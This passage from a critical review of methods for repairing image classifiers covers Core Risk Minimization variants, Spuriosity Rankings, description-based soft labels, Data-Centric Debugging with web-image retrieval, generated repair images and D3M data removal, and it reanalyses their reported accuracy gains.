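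The gradient penalty has a different weakness. It flattens the network's response to context at the training pictures, but the response can still bend between them. For a simplified model, Heo and colleagues prove that the penalty works only if the whole function is very smooth, and so much smoothing can cost accuracy. Training on perturbations instead gives an upper limit on how much the output can change when the irrelevant input changes:

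change in output ≤ 2 · C · r · δ_max · f_max

Here r is the expected roughness of the function, δ_max is the largest distance between an irrelevant input and its nearest training value, and f_max is the largest output. C measures the gaps in training as the greatest distance, along the irrelevant input, from any possible input to one on which the trained model has a low loss. A thorough search for harmful perturbations makes C small, so the limit can be tight even for a function that isn't very smooth.

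Heo and colleagues also used Salient ImageNet, but only about 600 pictures from six classes, with a pretrained ResNet-18. The gradient penalty raised RCS from 0.479 to 0.525, but accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3%. Worst-case perturbations raised RCS to 0.587 with 93.8% accuracy, and the two together raised it to 0.650 with 94.6%. A quarter of the pictures were used for testing, so the combined method's 1.8-point loss in accuracy amounts to about three pictures. They report no result for random noise on this dataset. On ISIC, the combined method took seven times as long to train as ERM.

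### Retraining on pictures that lack the cue

The Maryland group itself soon turned away from noise. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, object that corrupting spurious regions produces pictures unlike those a model normally sees. Singla and Feizi are among the paper's authors. Their alternative ranks the unaltered pictures in each class by how strongly they show its spurious features:

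spuriosity of x = average over the class's spurious neurons of (activation on x − class mean) / class standard deviation

A picture of an otter in water scores higher than one of an otter on land. The "spurious gap" is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation pictures of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring. All 89 models in the study had a gap, usually between 10 and 30 percentage points.

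Wang and colleagues reduced the gap by retraining only the final layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures from each of the 357 classes with a known spurious feature. This took minutes on one graphics processor. The gap fell below 5 points, while validation accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gap, so the choice of pictures mattered. Retraining on pictures the model had misclassified also failed to close it, and lowered accuracy more.

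The 5-point gap is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers stopped training as soon as the gap fell below 5 points. They also used the same neurons to select pictures for training and testing, so the method shares some of CoRM's circularity. But the pictures are real, and the gain cannot come from tolerance to noise.

The rankings are also a reason to doubt that a higher RCS after CoRM means better results on new backgrounds. Zero-shot CLIP had the lowest RCS of the 42 models when tested with noise, yet on natural pictures without the usual cues it did better than its accuracy on pictures with them would predict.

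In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 points lower for the highest-ranked pictures, which also show much of the car. "Car" is a reasonable answer for such a picture, so the drop is partly due to allowing only one label per picture. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked validation pictures contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. A core mask could help because it shows which object the label refers to.

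### Descriptions in place of masks

Researchers can now use language models to specify core features without masks. In *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024), Li, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to briefly describe each class's visible features, leaving out the surroundings. For a cougar, the description mentions a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head. They then used CLIP to score how well each training picture fits the description.

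In one picture of a balance beam, changing the background lowered the picture's match with an ordinary caption by 28.6%, but lowered its match with the description by only 1.7%. Changing the beam itself lowered the match with the description by 57% and slightly raised the match with the caption.

Li and colleagues turn these scores into soft labels. The picture that best fits its class description gets a probability of 1 for that class, and poorer fits get less, with the remainder shared among other classes. They then fine-tune CLIP to minimise

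ordinary loss + λ · loss on the soft labels

where λ sets the weight of the core features. For a large CLIP model, the method improved on the best previous one in three tests with real changes in the data. Average accuracy on five variants of ImageNet rose from 75.9% to 77.1%. On iWildCam, which has wildlife pictures from camera traps in new locations, the score rose from 47.1 to 51.8. On FMoW, a collection of satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 50.7% to 53.1%.

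These tests are closer to real use than tests with added noise, but they don't isolate spurious features. The soft labels come from CLIP before fine-tuning, so part of the benefit may come from keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original. The descriptions also seem to matter. With a slightly smaller CLIP model, the iWildCam score in new locations was 49.2 with descriptions and 45.1 with ordinary captions.

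*StarFT* (2025) uses language models to write labels that include spurious context. Fine-tuning then keeps the model's responses to those labels close to the original model's, which limits how much more it learns about the context.

Li and colleagues also tested training without the ordinary loss, the part that lets the model use context. A model trained on the core features alone scored 46.3 in new locations, better than the 41.9 for ordinary training but below the 49.2 for both together. In familiar locations it scored 51.7, lower than both ordinary training (56.0) and the combination (61.8). Keeping context helped even when the locations changed, much as Singla and colleagues had argued with the matchstick.

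## Data-Centric Debugging: retraining on web images that resemble the failures

Whereas Core Risk Minimization changes how a network learns from the pictures it already has, Data-Centric Debugging (DCD) adds new ones. *Data-Centric Debugging* (Singla, Chegini and colleagues, 2022) considers a classifier that fails on some kind of picture, such as scans from a new hospital or people wearing face masks. The developers have a few examples of the failure, and collecting more would be expensive. If they only add these examples to the training set, the network may learn those pictures and little else. The web has a huge supply of pictures with weak labels, which nobody has checked, such as the search term that returned the picture. DCD searches this supply for pictures that look like the failures and retrains the network with them.

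The method addresses gaps in training data, whether or not a spurious feature is involved. Singla's dissertation offers it as the remedy for the failure modes that his earlier work discovered. For example, a classifier that fails on images of band aids without fingers might well improve after training on more such images. But the experiments test only whether accuracy improves, not whether the classifier relies less on spurious features.

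### Choosing the pictures

The failures come from ImageNet-V2, a test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. Singla and colleagues tested 20 accurate pretrained networks on it and kept the 160 classes in which all 20 misclassified the same three or more images. They searched Flickr for every name of each class, such as "junco" and "snowbird", and collected up to 30,000 results per name. After they removed images that appeared under several classes, 952,951 remained.

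ImageNet-V2's pictures also came from Flickr, so some of the test pictures could have been in this pool. To remove near-copies, the researchers compared pictures by their features in a robust ResNet-50, Φᵣ. For each class i they set a threshold,

τ(i) = min ‖Φᵣ(x) − Φᵣ(z)‖², over ImageNet training pictures x and test pictures z of class i

and discarded any web picture that was no further than this from a test picture of its class. The filter removed only 929 pictures. It is lenient because τ(i) is a minimum: if ImageNet itself has one near-copy across its training and test sets, the threshold for that class is close to zero.

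ImageNet-V2 consists of three overlapping sets of pictures. The researchers trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet and collected its errors on ImageNet-V2 in the 160 classes. The 1,031 errors on MatchedFrequency, the hardest set, became the seed set, and the 719 errors on pictures found only in the other two sets became the heldout set. The researchers used only the seed set to search for new pictures, so they could use the heldout set to test whether the repair extends to other failures.

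The distance between a seed picture x and a web picture z is

d(x, z) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖²

where Φ(x) is the list of activations in a network's penultimate layer. That network doesn't have to be the one under repair, and the best results came from a small DINO transformer called ViT-S/8. For each class, the matching then works as follows:

1. Compute the distance from every seed picture to every web picture that a search for that class returned.
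2. Find the closest pair, assign the web picture to the seed picture, and take the web picture out of the pool.
3. When a seed picture has its full quota, stop matching it.
4. Repeat until every seed picture has its quota.

Removing matched pictures from the pool prevents two similar seed pictures from being matched to the same web pictures. The researchers first ran the procedure with a quota of 4 to build a validation set, for which they report no results. They then ran it with a quota of 46, which gave 1,031 × 46 = 47,426 new training pictures, an increase of less than 4%. They trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet plus these pictures. The training set did not include the seed pictures.

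The weak labels keep each search within the right class. When the researchers ignored them and searched the whole pool for pictures similar to a misclassified king snake, the results contained no king snakes. A network trained to label these pictures as king snakes could learn to rely on whatever they shared with the original, such as the background.

### Results

Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2024) later published a revised version of the paper with more baselines. The table shows its main results.

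| Training | Heldout accuracy | ImageNet, 160 classes | ImageNet, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only (original) | 0% | 62.89% | 76.47% |
| Plus the seed pictures | 15.58% | 63.78% | 76.86% |
| Plus random web pictures | 20.17% | 63.91% | 76.37% |
| Semi-supervised, on the whole pool | 21.97% | 51.22% | 75.25% |
| Plus the whole pool | 23.09% | 49.22% | 75.07% |
| Semi-weakly supervised | 24.20% | 63.96% | 77.18% |
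| Plus DCD pictures | 29.62% | 64.62% | 76.54% |

The random web pictures are a good control because they come from the same searches as the DCD pictures and match them in number within each class. The two rows therefore differ only in how the pictures were chosen. Adding the whole pool gives 20 times as many pictures, but the wrong labels among them lower accuracy on ImageNet's own test pictures for the 160 classes by 13.67 points. The semi-supervised model, which uses an earlier model's predictions to learn from the pool, loses almost as much accuracy.

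The abstract of each version gives DCD's gain as 9.45 points, which is its lead over random pictures. This is meant to be its lead over the best baseline that keeps its accuracy on the ordinary test sets, so the whole pool doesn't count. The figure was correct in 2022, but the 2024 version adds a semi-weakly supervised model that scores 24.20% and also keeps its ImageNet accuracy, which reduces the lead to 5.42 points. The discussion still calls 23.09% the next best result. The stronger baseline had learned from a billion social-media pictures with hashtags, though, while DCD added fewer than 50,000 pictures.

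### How much of this is repair?

The original model scores 0% because the heldout set consists of its own errors. Any other network would get some of these pictures right, even one trained on the same data from a different random initialization. The obvious control is therefore a network retrained on ImageNet alone, but the table doesn't include one. The closest result is 15.58%, from the network trained on ImageNet plus the 1,031 seed pictures, which make up less than 0.1% of its training data.

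Readers can calculate from the published percentages how much of each gain is a real improvement. The heldout set is part of a larger group of 1,668 images, of which the original model classified 949 correctly. A retrained model's accuracy on the whole group shows how many of those 949 it gets wrong.

| Training | Old errors corrected | New errors made | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus the seed pictures | 112 | 119 | −7 |
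| Plus the whole pool | 166 | 217 | −51 |
| Plus random web pictures | 145 | 113 | +32 |
| Semi-weakly supervised | 174 | 147 | +27 |
| Plus DCD pictures | 213 | 97 | +116 |

Training with the seed pictures merely replaced old errors with new ones, so a heldout accuracy of about 15% can mean no improvement. DCD corrected the most errors and made the fewest new ones, raising accuracy on the whole group from 56.89% to 63.85%. That gain is a fairer measure of the method than the rise from 0% to 29.62%.

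On the heldout set, the network retrained with DCD classifies 68 more pictures correctly than the one retrained on random pictures. This lead would be 3.6 standard errors even if the two networks had no correct answers in common, so the choice of test pictures is unlikely to explain it. The paper gives one figure per method and no spread, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs.

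Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, on its own failures. With slightly reworded instructions, the untrained model answered 10.0% of its held-out failures correctly. Training corrected 88.9% of its held-out failures on questions containing a negation, but accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.7% on negation questions that they had not selected for failure.

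They also checked 100 of the failures by hand and found that 37 had a wrong label and 18 were ambiguous. A correct answer to a mislabeled question looks like an error, so a collection of errors will contain a higher proportion of bad labels than the data it came from. Their questions were generated automatically, so ImageNet-V2's labels are probably better. But DCD also starts from errors, in classes chosen because 20 networks had failed on the same pictures. Singla and colleagues show several such pictures that are clearly labeled correctly, but they don't estimate how many have wrong or ambiguous labels.

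### Harder failures and other doubts

The 2022 version includes a harder test, which the main text of the 2024 version leaves out. Its seed and heldout sets contain only pictures that all 20 networks misclassified, so retraining from a fresh start is less likely to correct them on its own. DCD classified only 8.33% of the heldout pictures correctly, compared with 7.95% for the whole pool and 3.03% for random pictures. With 264 heldout pictures, DCD's lead is 14 pictures over random selection and just one over the whole pool, though DCD avoided the drop in ImageNet accuracy that using the whole pool caused.

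The seed and heldout sets are also less alike than Singla and colleagues suggest when they describe them as samples from the same distribution of errors. The sets that make up ImageNet-V2 differ in how consistently human annotators matched the pictures to their labels, and MatchedFrequency, the source of the seed set, is the hardest. Across all 1,000 classes, the original model scores 63.70% on MatchedFrequency and 76.12% on the pictures found only in the other sets. This probably makes the heldout test harder for DCD, since the new pictures resemble a somewhat different kind of failure from those in the heldout set.

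Selecting pictures by similarity matters much less on ImageNet's own test pictures. In the 160 classes, DCD beats selecting pictures at random by 5.04 points on the ImageNet-V2 group of 1,668 but by only 0.71 points on ImageNet. This gap is reasonable because a targeted method should help most with pictures like its targets, but a developer shouldn't expect a broad gain in accuracy.

It is also unclear why the chosen pictures help. They are meant to help by showing the object in the same unusual setting as the failure. But they may also be labeled more accurately, because a web picture that closely resembles a picture of a real king snake is more likely to contain one than a random search result. A useful control would have been to retrain on web pictures that resemble ordinary, correctly classified pictures of the class.

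### Which features to search with

Before choosing a network for the search, Singla and colleagues compared four on FOCUS, a dataset that labels both the object and its setting, such as a bird in snow. For each picture, they found the 25 nearest neighbours and counted how many shared its object and how many its setting. ViT-S/8 scored highest on both. With every network, neighbours shared the object far more often than the setting, which fits the suspicion that the search works partly by cleaning up labels.

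The researchers conclude that DINO features are significantly better for this purpose than those of a ResNet. The heldout results give this little support:

| Features used for the search | Heldout accuracy | Pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 29.62% | 213 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 28.09% | 202 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 26.98% | 194 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 26.84% | 193 |

ViT-S/8 leads the standard ResNet-50 by 11 pictures, and the other DINO model does worse than the standard ResNet-50. DINO's advantage is clearer on the seed set (about 36% against 32% or 33%), but those pictures guided the search.

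The standard ResNet-50 in this comparison is the network being repaired, so its features did nearly as well at finding images to fix its own mistakes. They may be less useful for finding patterns among those mistakes. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, trained a simple classifier to separate a model's errors from its correct answers. The classifier worked best on CLIP's features. On the model's own features, it mostly reproduced the model's confidence.

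The 2022 version also argues for penultimate-layer features because they are smaller and faster to search. LPIPS, an established measure of visual similarity, describes each image with 484,992 numbers, compared with 2,048 for a ResNet-50. Searching a million images took 1,148 seconds with LPIPS and 5 seconds with the ResNet-50 features.

### What people still have to supply

DCD needs neither masks nor an explanation of why the classifier failed. It does need the correct label for each seed image to identify the failures, and in this experiment ImageNet-V2 already included those labels. It also needs search terms, or another source of weak labels, that return the right kind of object. For MRI scans, Singla and colleagues suggest drawing on a network of hospitals and taking weak labels from patient information or a model's top predictions.

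The source must also contain enough suitable pictures. Heldout accuracy tended to be higher in classes with more web pictures, but not when the pictures were chosen at random. A larger pool seems to offer closer matches, so DCD may work least well for rare objects, where it is most needed.

Later work reuses targeted retrieval. *HiBug2* (2025) sorts an ImageNet model's errors into groups, then chooses 500 repair images from a pool built with several image search engines. Users of *VISLIX* (2025) identify groups of failures by eye, and the system retrieves similar images from the training set for one more epoch of training. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives similar training images more weight. Reusing training images avoids the noise of web labels, but only works if the training set contains suitable examples.

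### Generating pictures instead

If the web has no suitable pictures, an image generator may be able to make them. In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) asked ChatGPT to list unusual backgrounds for each class, such as a jungle for a Siberian husky. CLIP then picked the background that best fitted each failure, and Stable Diffusion made pictures of the object against the backgrounds picked most often. Only the network's final layer needed retraining. Chegini and Feizi object that DCD doesn't describe failures in a form people can understand, whereas their method names a background.

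For a ResNet-50, heldout accuracy rose from 0% to 27.17%, compared with 10.72% when the prompts named only the class. Chegini and Feizi infer that more than 21% of the errors came from wrong associations with backgrounds. But the 0% baseline is again misleading. On 20,000 separate test pictures, accuracy rose only from 76.31% to 76.71%, a net gain of 80 pictures. If the network corrected errors there at the same 27% rate, it fixed about 1,290 and made about 1,210 new ones. The results with class-name prompts for four DINO models are identical to those for four ResNets, which suggests a copying error.

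Real pictures, where they exist, seem to be a better choice than generated ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion with real ones retrieved from LAION-2B, the dataset Stable Diffusion was trained on. On a test of recognising aircraft models, 139,000 generated pictures raised CLIP's accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved pictures raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved pictures did at least as well as generated ones on all five tasks. Geng and colleagues still see a use for generators in producing combinations that the original dataset lacks. An object in a very unusual place may be one such combination.

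In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts named only the class, newer generators tended to produce worse classifiers, because their images were attractive but less varied. Detailed captions helped. The loss of variety should matter less when repairing a classifier, because the generated images are added to real ones, but it is still a reason to filter them. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) filter generated images with a vision-language model and report fewer errors on rare cases without new failures.

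Chai, Qi and colleagues argue for involving people in debugging again in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper. They list DCD among automatic methods that they say typically depend on unreliable pixel-level explanations, but DCD uses no explanations. In their method, workers look at a failure and name the object that misled the classifier and the one it should have used. A generator then makes pictures containing the useful object. On 12 kinds of indoor scene, accuracy rose from 86.75% to 89.92%. Selecting real pictures by similarity, roughly as DCD does, reached 87.45% at best, and replacing the workers with GPT-4 reached 87.42%.

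### Removing harmful examples

Another approach takes pictures out of the training set. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), call theirs D3M. It approximates a model's confidence in the correct answer for a test picture z as a sum over the training pictures:

confidence on z ≈ Σᵢ τ(z)ᵢ

Here τ(z)ᵢ estimates how much training picture i helps or harms the prediction. D3M averages these effects within each group of validation pictures, such as old women, and combines the groups into one score for each training picture:

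Aᵢ = Σ_g w_g · τ(g)ᵢ, with w_g proportional to exp(loss on group g)

Groups on which the model does badly therefore count for more. D3M removes every training picture with a negative score and retrains the model.

In one test of D3M, a classifier labeled people in photographs as young or old after training on data with too many old men and young women. D3M raised the classifier's accuracy on the worst group from 56.7% to 75.6%. It removed about 10,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, whereas balancing the groups would have removed 30,000. Many of the pictures with the most negative scores were mislabeled, so part of the benefit came from cleaning the data. D3M also improved accuracy on the worst group in several ImageNet classes with known biases, though each class had only 50 test pictures.

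A version of D3M that finds the groups automatically did about as well on the age task (76.0%), so the method can work without anyone collecting failures or search terms. But it estimates the effects by averaging over 100 trained models, which takes a lot of compute for a large network. It also can help only if enough examples of the neglected kind remain. If the training set has no images of band aids without fingers, someone still has to add them.
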